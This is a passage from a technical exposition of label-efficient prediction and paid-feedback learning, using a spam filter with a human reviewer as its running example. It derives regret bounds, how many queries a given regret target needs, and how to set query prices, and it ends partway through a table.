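The total weight also falls whenever the filter does badly. Let $\tilde\ell_t$ be the average of the policies' estimated losses in round $t$, weighted by the probabilities with which the filter picks them. The inequality $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ leads to

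$$\ln \frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} \;\le\; -\eta \tilde\ell_t + \frac{\eta^2}{2q}\, \tilde\ell_t.$$

The last term contains $1/q$ because a single estimated loss can be that large. Summing over all rounds and combining the two inequalities bounds the filter's total estimated loss in terms of that of policy $i$. In expectation, estimated losses equal true losses, and the filter's total loss is at most $T$. This leaves

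$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2q}.$$

The first term is large when the filter learns too slowly and keeps following poor policies. The second is large when it learns too fast and overreacts to individual answers, which are noisier the more rarely it asks. The learning rate above makes the two terms equal, and the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\le\; T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}.$$

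For the filter with 10,000 queries, this bound is about 37,200 more errors than the best policy makes, or 3.7% of all items. *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring* (Audibert and Bubeck, 2010) halved the bound to $T\sqrt{\ln N/(2m)}$, or about 18,600, without changing the algorithm. It doubled the learning rate and used a sharper inequality, which turns the second term into $\eta T/(8q)$.

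These bounds don't assume that any policy is perfect, and they are much larger as a result. With 300 queries, Helmbold and Panizza's algorithm makes at most about 33,200 mistakes if one of the 1,000 policies is always right. Without that assumption, even the halved bound is about 107,000. If some policy is perfect, the filter can discard any policy after one error, and the bound falls as $1/m$. Otherwise the filter has to compare error rates statistically, and the bound falls only as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

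### Strict limits and single runs

A filter that tosses a coin for every item uses 10,000 queries on average, with a standard deviation of about 100. If 10,000 is a strict limit, the average must be lower. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi reduce $q$ to $(m - \sqrt{2m\ln(4/\delta)})/T$, which keeps the probability of exceeding the limit below $\delta/4$. For $\delta = 0.01$, the filter then makes about 9,650 queries on average and exceeds the limit with a probability of at most 0.25%.

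On a stream fixed in advance, the strict limit makes little difference to the expected regret. The smaller number of queries raises Audibert and Bubeck's bound from 18,600 to 18,900. Even if running out of queries added a million errors, a 0.25% chance of that would add only 2,500 to the bound, for a total of about 21,400.

For single runs, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the filter stays within its limit and has a regret of at most

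$$2T\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{m}} + 6T\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ this bound is about 268,000. Audibert and Bubeck lower it to $T\sqrt{27\ln(2N/\delta)/m}$, or about 182,000, with an algorithm that doesn't require $\delta$ as an input. Both figures are several times the expected-regret bound, and both proofs use loose constants, so regret in typical runs may well be much lower.

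If spammers react to the filter's decisions, the best policy can differ from run to run, but the bounds of 37,200 and 18,600 compare the filter only with the policy that is best on average over all runs. For a comparison with the best policy of each run, Audibert and Bubeck prove an expected regret of at most $T\sqrt{27\ln(6N)/m}$ under a strict limit, which is about 153,000 for the filter. An operator who expects such spammers therefore has a much weaker guarantee from the same 10,000 queries.

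### The lower bound for two policies

To see why no algorithm can beat the $1/\sqrt{m}$ rate, suppose there are only two policies, "block everything" and "pass everything", and two possible worlds, A and B. A fair coin decides which world the filter is in. Each item should be blocked, independently of the others, with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ in world A and $1/2 - \varepsilon$ in world B.

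On average, the better policy is wrong about a fraction $1/2 - \varepsilon$ of the items, and the worse policy about $1/2 + \varepsilon$. Each time the filter makes the decision that is worse in its world, its expected regret grows by $2\varepsilon$. To avoid this, it has to identify which world it is in from at most $m$ answers.

Among $m$ answers, the expected number of "block" answers is $m/2 + m\varepsilon$ in world A and $m/2 - m\varepsilon$ in world B. Chance moves the actual number up or down by about $\sqrt{m}/2$. The worlds are therefore hard to tell apart unless $m\varepsilon$ is at least comparable to $\sqrt{m}$, which is the same as saying that $m\varepsilon^2$ is at least of order 1. The best the filter can do is go with the majority of its answers. For 10,000 queries and a million items, three sizes of $\varepsilon$ have these effects:

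| $\varepsilon$ | Expected "block" answers in A and B | Chance that the majority is misleading | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 5,002.5 and 4,997.5 | 48% | 240 |
| 0.0025 | 5,025 and 4,975 | 31% | 1,540 |
| 0.025 | 5,250 and 4,750 | less than 1 in a million | less than 1 |

The regret is highest when the bias $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. If the bias is much smaller, the filter is nearly guessing, but its wrong decisions add little regret. Wrong decisions add more regret when the bias is much larger, but the filter almost never makes them.

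Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi choose $\varepsilon = 1/(4\sqrt{m})$, the middle row of the table. They show that the chance of a wrong decision is then at least 0.28 in every round, for every $m$. The regret is therefore at least

$$2 \cdot \frac{1}{4\sqrt{m}} \cdot 0.28 \cdot T \;=\; 0.14\,\frac{T}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

For the filter, this is 1,400. Some stream must be at least this bad, as in Helmbold and Panizza's proof. The bound also covers randomized filters, since each amounts to a random choice among deterministic ones.

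The proof lets the filter use all 10,000 of its answers from the first item on, so the regret in this argument doesn't come from a slow start. Even with all those answers, the filter couldn't reliably determine which world it was in at any point in the stream.

Adding more policies to the class doesn't weaken the bound. The best of 1,000 policies does at least as well as the better of these two, and the others' recommendations contain no information about the bias.

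### The lower bound for many policies

With more policies, the filter has more to learn from the same number of answers. In Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's hard example, each item falls at random into one of $d$ visible categories, such as languages. Each category has its own hidden bias, so slightly more than half of the items deserve blocking in one language and slightly less than half in another. A policy decides for each category whether to block its items, so there are $N = 2^d$ policies.

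The filter now faces $d$ separate versions of the two-world problem and has only about $m/d$ answers for each. Putting $m/d$ in place of $m$ in the rate $T/\sqrt{m}$ gives $T\sqrt{d/m}$, and $d$ is $\log_2 N$. The exact theorem is that some loss function and some stream force every algorithm to have an expected regret of at least

$$0.0384\; T\sqrt{\frac{\log_2 N}{m}},$$

provided $N$ is a power of 2 and $m$ lies between $4(\sqrt{3}-1)^2 \log_2 N$, or about $2.14\log_2 N$, and $T$. The lower limit is easy to meet. For 1,024 policies it is 22 queries.

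A class of 1,000 policies can contain 512 of these lists, so $d = 9$. With 10,000 queries the bound is about 1,150, which is less than the 1,400 from the two-policy argument. The proof for many policies uses cruder estimates, so its bound exceeds the two-policy bound only when $N$ is at least $2^{14}$, or 16,384 policies. The theorem still shows that the factor $\sqrt{\ln N}$ in the upper bound is necessary.

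*On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) restates the 2005 lower bound with a better constant. If the best policy errs on about half the items, the bound is $0.19\,T\sqrt{\ln(N-1)/m}$, as long as $m$ is between $0.29\ln(N-1)$ and $T$. With 1,000 policies, 10,000 queries and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, this is about 5,000. Audibert and Bubeck give a shorter proof with a constant of 0.03 and the stricter condition $m \ge N$.

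However, these two versions assume the agent chooses a policy before seeing what the policies recommend. In the hard streams, each policy errs independently of the others, so a filter that sees all 1,000 recommendations can often combine them into a better decision than any one policy would make. If each policy were wrong 45% of the time, for example, the majority would almost always be right. The bound of 5,000 therefore applies to an agent that chooses blindly among 1,000 options, but only the weaker bounds apply to the filter.

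### Why choosing the queries cleverly does not help

In the two worlds, a filter gets no more from its budget by asking only about items that look informative, or by letting earlier answers guide its next query, than by tossing a coin. It has to decide whether to ask about an item before it knows the answer, and each answer is an independent draw with the same bias. For example, if it asks only after it has passed three items in a row, the answers it collects have the same distribution as the answers for the first $m$ items would have. A gambler who sits out some spins of a roulette wheel likewise faces the same odds on the rest. Mitra and Gopalan spell out this step, which is a standard result in probability theory.

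Asking only when the policies disagree doesn't save queries either. The policies "block everything" and "pass everything" disagree about every item. In the example with $2^d$ policies, exactly half recommend blocking any given item, so the amount of disagreement is the same for every item.

In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) note that the optimal strategy in the worst case is to decide whether to query by tossing a coin, regardless of what has happened before. Their own algorithm needs far fewer queries when one policy is clearly the best, so an adaptive rule can be worth using, but it cannot improve the worst-case rate.

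### From a regret target to a number of queries

An operator usually starts with a regret target and wants to know how many queries it takes. Solving the upper bounds for $m$ shows that a regret of at most $R$ is guaranteed with

$$m = 2\left(\frac{T}{R}\right)^2 \ln N \quad\text{queries, or}\quad m = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{T}{R}\right)^2 \ln N$$

with Audibert and Bubeck's constant. In the other direction, the two-policy argument implies that no algorithm can guarantee a regret of $R$ with fewer than $0.0196\,(T/R)^2$ queries. Because of the square, halving the regret takes four times as many queries. The number of policies matters much less, and going from 1,000 policies to a million only doubles the number of queries that the guarantee requires.

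How the number of queries grows with the horizon depends on the target. The next table uses the first formula with 1,000 policies. All three targets allow a regret of 10,000 over a million items, but they diverge over a billion:

| Target | Queries for $T$ = 1 million | Regret allowed for $T$ = 1 billion | Queries for $T$ = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R = 10\sqrt{T}$ | 138,000 | 316,000 | 138 million |
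| $R = T^{2/3}$ | 138,000 | 1 million | 13.8 million |
| $R = 0.01\,T$ | 138,000 | 10 million | 138,000 |

A filter that sees every correct answer achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. To keep that rate, it needs answers on a constant share of the items, about 14% in the table. The lower bound shows that some constant share is unavoidable, though the share it proves necessary for $R = 10\sqrt{T}$ is only 0.02%. Human work therefore grows in proportion to the number of items, however long the filter has been learning.

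If a regret of order $T^{2/3}$ is acceptable, the number of queries also grows like $T^{2/3}$. The share of items people must check falls from 14% to 1.4% as the stream becomes a thousand times longer.

The last target fixes the average excess error, $\delta = R/T$, at 1%. The number of queries is then $2\ln N/\delta^2$, or $\ln N/(2\delta^2)$ with the better constant. It does not depend on the horizon $T$, for the same reason that the sample an opinion poll needs for a given margin of error hardly depends on the size of the country. This is why Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi compare $m$ to a sample size. The filter still has to spread the queries over the whole stream, so with a billion items it would query about one in 7,200.

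### What 10,000 or 100,000 queries can guarantee

For the filter with a million items and 1,000 policies, the original bound guarantees an average excess error of 1% with about 138,000 queries. Audibert and Bubeck's version lowers this to about 34,500. The two-policy lower bound rules out such a guarantee only below 196 queries. The smallest sufficient number is therefore between 196 and about 34,500, and an operator who needs the guarantee has to plan for the upper figure.

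For a target of 0.1%, the formulas give 13.8 million or 3.5 million queries, but there are only a million items. Even if the reviewer labelled every one of them, the bounds would guarantee only 0.37% and 0.19%.

Upper bounds alone can't rule out regret of 0.1%, but a short calculation shows that it is impossible for some classes of 1,000 policies. Suppose that the correct decision on each item is a fair coin toss, and that each policy also recommends blocking or passing at random, independently of the others. Any filter then makes 500,000 errors on average, even with unlimited feedback. Each policy also averages 500,000 errors, with a standard deviation of 500. But the best of the 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below that average, so it makes about 1,620 fewer errors. The expected regret is therefore about 0.16% of the items.

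This floor doesn't depend on $m$, and it exceeds the two-policy bound once the filter has more than about 7,500 queries. The following table compares Audibert and Bubeck's guarantee with the larger of the two lower bounds:

| Queries | Guaranteed average excess error | No algorithm can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9% | 0.44% |
| 10,000 | 1.9% | 0.16% |
| 100,000 | 0.59% | 0.16% |
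| 1,000,000 | 0.19% | 0.16% |

When every item is labelled, the guaranteed upper bound and the lower bound are nearly equal. With fewer queries, they differ by a factor of about 4 to 13. Since the upper bound is almost exact in the fully labelled case, it is probably the better estimate of the filter's true worst case, and the lower bounds for small budgets are probably too weak.

### Vanishing average regret with very few queries

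One result seems to contradict these numbers. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a filter can bring its average regret $R/T$ to zero with a number of queries that grows only slightly faster than $\log_2 T \cdot \log_2\log_2 T$, which is about 86 for a million items. The convergence is almost sure (it happens with probability 1 over an infinite run), a property called Hannan consistency. An earlier version of the result, in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2004), used on the order of $\ln T\,(\ln\ln T)^2$ queries.

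The algorithm divides the stream into epochs that double in length and restarts the forecaster in each one with a slightly larger query budget. There are about $\log_2 T$ epochs, and each needs some queries, which accounts for the first factor. The second factor comes from requiring almost sure convergence. The regret bound may fail in any epoch with a small probability, and these probabilities have to shrink fast enough that it fails in only finitely many epochs. The budget per epoch therefore has to grow slightly faster than the logarithm of the epoch's number. If only the expected average regret had to vanish, any number of queries that grows without limit would be enough, however slowly it grows.

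This is consistent with the theorem, which places no limit on how slowly the average regret falls. The guaranteed average excess error is $\sqrt{\ln N/(2m)}$, which goes to zero whenever $m$ goes to infinity. With 86 queries and 1,000 policies, it is 20%. If the stream grows from a million items to a trillion, the expression above rises to about 212 queries, and the guaranteed error falls only to 13%. Reaching 1% at this rate of asking would require a stream whose number of items has about 900 digits.

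## When each query has a price

An operator who pays for every answer has to choose how many to buy. Adding the charge for $m$ queries, at a price of $c$ each, to the fixed-budget bound gives a bound on the total:

$$T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}} + cm.$$

More queries lower the first term and raise the second. With the best balance, their sum grows like $T^{2/3}$, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case.

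### The best number of queries

The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to $m$ is zero:

$$-\frac{T\sqrt{2\ln N}}{2m^{3/2}} + c = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \left(\frac{T^2\ln N}{2c^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

At this point the regret term is exactly twice the charge for queries. The total is therefore $3cm$, which equals

$$3\left(\frac{c\,T^2\ln N}{2}\right)^{1/3} \approx\; 2.4\; c^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\,(\ln N)^{1/3}.$$

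For the filter with a million items, 1,000 policies and $c = 1$, the best number of queries is about 15,100, which gives a bound of about 30,200 on regret and 45,300 on the total. With Audibert and Bubeck's sharper constant, the best number of queries falls to about 9,500 and the bound on the total to about 28,600.

The filter queries each item with a probability of 1.5%. It needs no safety margin for runs with more queries than usual, because the price applies to the average number of queries. If the stream grows to a billion items, the number of queries rises to 1.5 million, but the probability of querying each item falls to 0.15%.

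The formula fails at extreme prices. Below a price of about 0.002, it gives more queries than there are items, so the filter should ask about every item. Above about 5,400, even the sharper bound on the total exceeds 500,000, which the filter can guarantee without asking anything by tossing a coin for each item.

### Why no algorithm can beat $T^{2/3}$

The lower bound uses the same two worlds as the fixed-budget proof. Items deserve blocking with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ in world A and $1/2-\varepsilon$ in world B. Telling the worlds apart takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers, which cost $c/\varepsilon^2$. A filter that doesn't tell them apart and guesses wrong loses about $\varepsilon T$. Both amounts equal $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when $\varepsilon = (c/T)^{1/3}$.

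With $c = 1$ and a million items, this happens at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The filter needs about 10,000 answers to find out, and would make about 10,000 extra errors if it didn't. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 100 answers are enough. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it would need a million answers to avoid about 1,000 errors, so guessing is better.

A full proof has to cover filters that decide as they go when to ask and when to stop:

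1. Let $M$ be the expected number of queries in whichever world the filter asks less. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how differently the filter can behave in the two worlds. For small $\varepsilon$, the probability that it blocks a given item differs between them by at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{M}$.
2. Passing is the worse decision in world A, and blocking is the worse one in world B. For every item, the probabilities of these two mistakes therefore add up to at least $1 - 2\varepsilon\sqrt{M}$. Each mistake adds $2\varepsilon$ to the expected regret, so the regret averaged over the two worlds is at least $\varepsilon T(1-2\varepsilon\sqrt{M})$.
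3. The queries add at least $cM$ on average. The total is therefore at least $\varepsilon T(1-2\varepsilon\sqrt{M}) + cM$.
4. The filter may choose $M$. The choice that makes this expression smallest is $M = (\varepsilon^2T/c)^2$, which leaves $\varepsilon T - \varepsilon^4T^2/c$.
5. The adversary may choose $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = (c/4T)^{1/3}$, the total is at least

$$\frac{3}{4}\left(\frac{c}{4}\right)^{1/3}T^{2/3} \approx\; 0.47\;c^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

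For the filter at $c = 1$ this is about 4,700, a sixth of the 28,600 that the sharper upper bound guarantees.

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, proved a lower bound of the same order, $\Omega(c^{1/3}T^{2/3})$, for bandits, which are agents that can learn only about the action they just took. The filter can instead use one answer to grade all 1,000 policies. Their motivating example is also content moderation, where reliable labels take human time.

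Krueger and colleagues explain why ordinary bandits, which observe their rewards without paying for queries, achieve regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. An ordinary bandit compares two close actions by playing them, and each play of the worse one loses an amount proportional to the gap $\varepsilon$. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ plays it needs therefore lose about $1/\varepsilon$ in total. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon T$ gives $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{T}$ and a regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. By contrast, a paid query costs $c$ regardless of the gap.

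### Queries that replace the decision

In the spam game, a query replaces the decision, so when the two labels are almost tied, the query's excess cost is only $c - 1/2$.

The lower-bound proof still works with $c - 1/2$ in place of $c$, provided $c$ is above 1/2. At $c = 1$, the bound over a million messages falls from 4,700 to about 3,750. At $c = 0.51$, it is about 1,000.

The saving is smaller on easier streams, because the label that a query replaces is less likely to be wrong. An operator therefore gains most by holding back items for a reviewer when the filter's confidence is lowest.

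### Revealing-action games

Mitra and Gopalan study a larger family of games that includes the spam game. Each game has a revealing action, whose feedback differs for every outcome. An agent that plays it learns everything about the round, at a loss of at most $c$. A chatbot that can hand a conversation to a human expert has such an action if the expert's reply shows how well every possible answer would have done.

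Their algorithm plays the revealing action with a fixed probability $\alpha$ in each round. In label-efficient prediction the budget determines this probability, but here the algorithm's designer can choose it. The regret bound contains a term $\alpha Tc$ for the revealing actions and another term that shrinks as $\alpha$ grows. Balancing them gives a regret of order

$$(Q^*\,T\ln K)^{1/3},$$

where $K$ is the number of actions to compare and $Q^*$ measures how much the loss of the best one varies over time. It is the sum of the squared differences between that action's loss in each round and its average loss. For losses of 0 and 1, $Q^*$ is at most $T/4$, which gives back the rate $T^{2/3}$. If the best action errs on 5% of a million items, $Q^*$ is 47,500 instead of 250,000, and the expression is about 43% smaller.

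However, the theorem doesn't help the filter at its actual size. It requires a learning rate of at most $1/(162K)$, which with 1,000 policies makes one term of the bound larger than three million, although regret can't exceed one million. The result shows that steady losses make information cheaper to use, but the bound is too loose for planning.

A perfect policy is the extreme case, because its loss never varies. Adding a price of $c$ per query to Helmbold and Panizza's bound for that case gives a total of about $2\sqrt{cT\log_2 N}$. For the filter at $c = 1$, the total is about 6,300, including about 3,200 queries but not errors on the items it asks about.

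### When queries and mistakes have no common unit

To put a price on each query, the operator must be able to measure queries and mistakes on the same scale. Agarwal, Gentile and Marinov (2023), in *Leveraging User-Triggered Supervision in Contextual Bandits*, consider a case where this is difficult. A program suggests the next word while someone types. If the suggestion is poor, the user ignores it and types the right word, so the program gets a label without querying. The program has to maximise a reward, such as time saved, and also keep its suggestions close to the words users want. Time saved is measured in seconds, while closeness requires some measure of similarity between words.

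Users volunteer labels only after bad suggestions, so these labels are a biased sample. If users never reveal the word they wanted, the program can't learn to satisfy the similarity requirement. Agarwal and colleagues therefore assume that the program has a revealing action, such as showing no suggestion, after which the user has to type the word.

They keep the two kinds of regret separate and prove a trade-off between them. If an algorithm's regret on the similarity requirement is at most $R_c$, its regret on the reward is at least of order $T/\sqrt{R_c}$ in some environment, unless the requirement leaves very little slack. In powers of $T$, a constraint regret of $T^\alpha$ forces a reward regret of $T^{1-\alpha/2}$. Over a million rounds and without constants, the possible combinations include these:

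| Constraint regret | Reward regret at least |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,160 |

The two are equal at $T^{2/3}$. The formula is the fixed-budget rate with $R_c$ in place of $m$, as expected if every revealing action adds a fixed amount to the constraint regret.

A simple algorithm keeps both regrets to order $T^{2/3}$. It first splits its time between random suggestions and the revealing action, then settles on the best mixture of policies it has found. If users withhold the right word only when the suggestion was already close to it, another algorithm reduces both regrets to order $\sqrt{T}$.

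### Finding the best action quickly

An operator might prefer an agent that finds the best action in as few rounds as possible and then stops experimenting. In *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) prove that this aim can conflict with low regret. They count each action as a query because it returns a noisy reward. The query complexity $d$ of a problem is roughly the fewest actions an algorithm needs to take to identify the best one with probability at least 3/4.

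In these problems, one group of actions has average rewards slightly above or below 1/2, and these averages together identify the best action in a second group. Estimating the averages is the quickest way to find the best action, but it requires taking actions from the first group, which are all poor choices.

For every $d$ there is a problem of this kind, with query complexity between $d$ and $80d$, where any algorithm that finds the best action within the horizon has worst-case regret of at least $d/128$. A standard bandit algorithm has regret of at most $8\sqrt{2T\log T}$ on the same problems. So if the horizon $T$ is a constant multiple of $d$, any algorithm that is sure to find the best action in time has worst-case regret linear in $T$, while the bandit algorithm has sublinear regret.

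The conflict disappears over long horizons, because a regret of $d/128$ is small compared with $\sqrt{T}$ once $T$ is much larger than $d^2$. Because of the constants, even with $T = d$, the lower bound exceeds the standard algorithm's guarantee only when $d$ is above roughly 36 million.

### Agents that pay to see their reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect the situations it meets later as well as its immediate reward. In Krueger and colleagues' active reinforcement learning, the agent picks an action at each step and then chooses whether to pay $c$ to see the reward that action earned. It receives the reward either way.

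This small change makes the usual exploration methods fail. Optimistic algorithms assume uncertain actions are as good as they could plausibly be. Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of the world at random and acts as if it were true. In both cases the agent plans as though it already knew the rewards, so it has no reason to query them and never learns what they are. Agents that weigh only the value of the next answer tend to stop too early, since a single answer rarely changes which action looks best.

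Krueger and colleagues argued that when rewards come from a fixed distribution, the best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a query knows no more at the next step and has less time left to use an answer. Their "mind-changing cost heuristic" is a stopping rule based on this argument. It estimates how many queries it would take for the second-best action to overtake the best one, and multiplies that number by the query cost $c$. The agent keeps querying only while this product is below some multiple of the regret it expects from committing now.

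In simulated bandits with 10,000 rounds and prices of 2 and 50, this rule never beat the best competing method, but it was more reliable across prices. Krueger and colleagues also tested agents that move through small artificial environments. In one, most states lay on a path that the agent had to take. Methods that estimated the value of each answer separately did best there, because they didn't query rewards that couldn't affect a decision. In a simple chain of states, methods that simulated several querying plans and picked one did better. An agent that never asked also did remarkably well in the chain when the price was high. The tests were small, and Krueger and colleagues didn't regard them as a rigorous evaluation.

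Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tried planning by simulation instead. They started with an existing algorithm that simulates many possible futures and picks the action with the best average result. This algorithm hardly ever made a query, because a simulated query looks worthwhile only if later simulated decisions use the answer, and in its simulations they did not. Their new version, BAMCP++, lets the simulated agent learn from simulated answers.

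BAMCP++ was close to optimal for horizons of more than 15 rounds when choosing between two actions with success rates of 20% and 80%, at a price of 0.5 per query. On 25 random environments with five states each, it averaged a return of 60.2, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that queries each action the first few times and 48.5 for the mind-changing heuristic. But the simple rule did better in some larger environments, in one case returning 42.9 to BAMCP++'s 32.9. The number of possible futures had grown much faster than the number BAMCP++ could simulate.

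Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) have since proved, in *The Price of Knowledge*, that an agent facing fixed reward distributions loses nothing by making all its queries at the start, even if some actions are more expensive to observe than others. This result doesn't carry over to adversarial streams, where the filter has to keep querying.

Other work covers agents that can buy information about actions they didn't take. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) gave an algorithm for adversarial losses with a total of order $(cK\ln K)^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T\ln K}$ for $K$ actions, and showed that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors. When observations are free, only the second term remains. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, extended the model to agents that see a description of each item first.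 One of their algorithms has a total of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, if an adversary chooses the losses. If the relation between items and losses stays fixed and one action is clearly best for each item, the total grows only like $\log T$. The algorithm requires the exact distribution of items as input, but not which of the two cases holds.

In later reinforcement-learning models, the penalty for feedback can depend on where the agent is and what the overseer is doing. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can turn monitoring on with a button. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but incurs a penalty. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The task and its rewards stay the same, but the agent no longer sees the rewards.

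### Setting the price

An operator sets $c$ by dividing the cost of a query by the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds per item and earns \$24 an hour, so each answer costs \$0.20. If a wrong decision does \$0.50 of damage on average, $c$ is 0.4. Schulze and Evans give a more expensive example, a medical trial in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. If a wrong treatment does £50,000 of harm, $c$ is 0.1, which is lower than in the first example even though each query costs far more.

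Delay adds to the price if the item has to wait for the answer. If waiting costs another \$0.10 per item, $c$ rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Waiting can still be cheaper than guessing first and then asking. When the filter is completely undecided about an item, guessing first costs 0.9 on average, 0.5 for the expected mistake and 0.4 for the answer, while holding the item costs 0.6.

Krueger and colleagues also point out that keeping a person on call is expensive in itself, and suggest letting the price of a query vary with the situation. For example, a query at night might cost more than one during office hours. When an agent acts much faster than a person can respond, paying more can't get it an immediate answer.

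When a salaried team is already fully occupied, the price of a query should reflect the work reviewers give up to answer it, not their wages. At 10,000 queries, one more answer lowers the original regret bound by about 1.9 errors, so a price of 1.9 errors per query would lead the filter to ask exactly 10,000 times. If reviewers could prevent more than 1.9 equally serious errors elsewhere in the time one answer takes, the operator should consider moving some of their time there. With the sharper constant, the figure is about 0.9.

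The number of queries is fairly sensitive to the price, but the total is much less so. For the filter, the original bound gives these values:

| Price $c$ | Best number of queries | Bound on regret | Bound on total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 326,000 | 6,500 | 9,800 |
| 0.1 | 70,200 | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| 1 | 15,100 | 30,200 | 45,300 |
| 10 | 3,260 | 65,100 | 97,700 |
| 100 | 700 | 140,000 | 210,000 |

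A price ten times as high cuts the number of queries by a factor of 4.6 and raises the total by a factor of 2.2.

Moderate errors in $c$ raise the bound on the total only slightly. If the operator sets the price at twice its true value, the filter queries too rarely, and the bound is 5% higher than with the right price. At half the true value, the filter queries too often, and the bound is 6% higher. A price ten times the true value raises the bound by 51%, and a price one tenth of the true value raises it by 86%. An operator who knows only that $c$ is between 0.32 and 3.2 can set it to 1, and the bound will be at most 18% above the best possible.

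## How the overseer's kind of answer changes the count

The bounds for budgets and prices assume that the reviewer gives the correct decision on an item after the filter has acted. Many oversight arrangements work differently. A moderator may decide a difficult post before it goes live, a customer may rate only the reply they received, and an annotator may say only which of two essays is better. Depending on the kind of answer, the same number of queries can lead to very different regret. Achieving regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ takes about $T^{3/4}$ queries if the reviewer answers in advance, but about $T$ for most other kinds of answer. If the overseer can only compare fragments of long outputs, even unlimited comparisons may not be enough.

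### Naming the best action in advance

Suppose the filter can send an item to the reviewer before deciding on it. The reviewer names the best decision, and the filter carries it out. Russo and colleagues call this a best-action query. If the filter learns nothing about the items it doesn't send, the minimax regret with $m$ such queries is of order

$$\min\left(\frac{T}{\sqrt m},\; \frac{T^2}{m^2}\right).$$

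The term $T/\sqrt m$ is the rate when answers come after the decision. The term $T^2/m^2$ is smaller than this once $m$ exceeds $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 for a million items.

This is a surprisingly large gain, since each advance answer prevents at most one mistake. The proof shows where it comes from. The filter runs exponential weights with learning rate $\eta$, as before, and queries each item with probability $q = m/T$. Let $L^*$ be the number of errors the best policy makes, and let $L$ be the number the filter would make if it ignored the reviewer's decisions and only learned from them. A standard bound for exponential weights is

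$$L \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\eta/q}\left(L^* + \frac{\ln N}{\eta}\right).$$

The fraction in front is the penalty for overreacting to single answers. But the filter makes no errors on the items it sends to the reviewer, so its actual loss is only $(1-q)L$. With $\eta = q^2$, the factor $1-q$ cancels the penalty exactly, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{q^2} \;=\; \frac{T^2\ln N}{m^2}.$$

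The advance answers remove a fixed share of the filter's errors and overreaction adds a fixed share, so the filter can learn much faster at no net loss. With 100,000 queries, its learning rate is 0.01 instead of about 0.0012.

For a million items and 1,000 policies, 100,000 answers given in advance guarantee an expected regret of at most 691, compared with about 5,900 if the answers come afterwards. The advantage starts at about 24,000 queries, below which the sharper of the earlier bounds is still the better guarantee. These figures allow the number of queries to vary around $m$. With a strict limit, the regret bound of Russo and colleagues doubles.

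Sometimes the filter learns of all its mistakes anyway, for example from user reports. The regret is then of order $\min(\sqrt T, T/m)$, so advance answers begin to help at about $\sqrt T$ queries. The same cancellation gives a bound of $(T\ln N)/m$. With 10,000 queries this is again 691, compared with about 1,860 for a filter that sees every loss but gets no advance answers.

To prove that these rates are the best possible, Russo and colleagues needed streams on which advance answers hardly help. The two worlds from the fixed-budget proof don't work because even the better policy errs on nearly half the items in them. There, 10,000 advance answers would prevent almost 5,000 errors, far more than the 1,400 added by uncertainty about which world the filter is in.

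Their streams instead use two policies that have equal losses on most items and differ on only a small share, $2s$. One policy is right on a share $s+\varepsilon$ of all items where they differ, the other on a share $s-\varepsilon$, and the filter doesn't know which is which. Leaving out constants, the argument runs as follows:

1. A query gains something only if the two policies differ and the better one is wrong. All $m$ queries together therefore gain at most about $sm$.
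2. A small $s$ keeps this gain low, but it also makes each observed difference more revealing. The filter can't identify the better policy as long as $s$ is at least about $\varepsilon^2 m$.
3. With $s = \varepsilon^2 m$, following the wrong policy loses about $\varepsilon T$, and the queries win back about $\varepsilon^2m^2$.
4. At $\varepsilon = T/m^2$ both amounts are of order $T^2/m^2$. With a somewhat smaller $\varepsilon$, the loss exceeds the gain, and the regret is still of that order.

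If the filter receives all losses, it has $T$ observations instead of $m$, and the same argument gives $T/m$. The constants in the formal theorem are so small that, for 100,000 queries out of a million items, the theorem rules out only an expected regret below 0.04 errors. It therefore establishes the rate but is no use for planning.

A regret of order $\sqrt T$ therefore takes about $T^{3/4}$ advance answers, instead of answers on a constant share of all items. The next table gives the number of queries that guarantees $R = 10\sqrt T$ with 1,000 policies, using the sharper constant for answers afterwards:

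| Items | Answers afterwards | Answers in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 34,500 | 26,300 |
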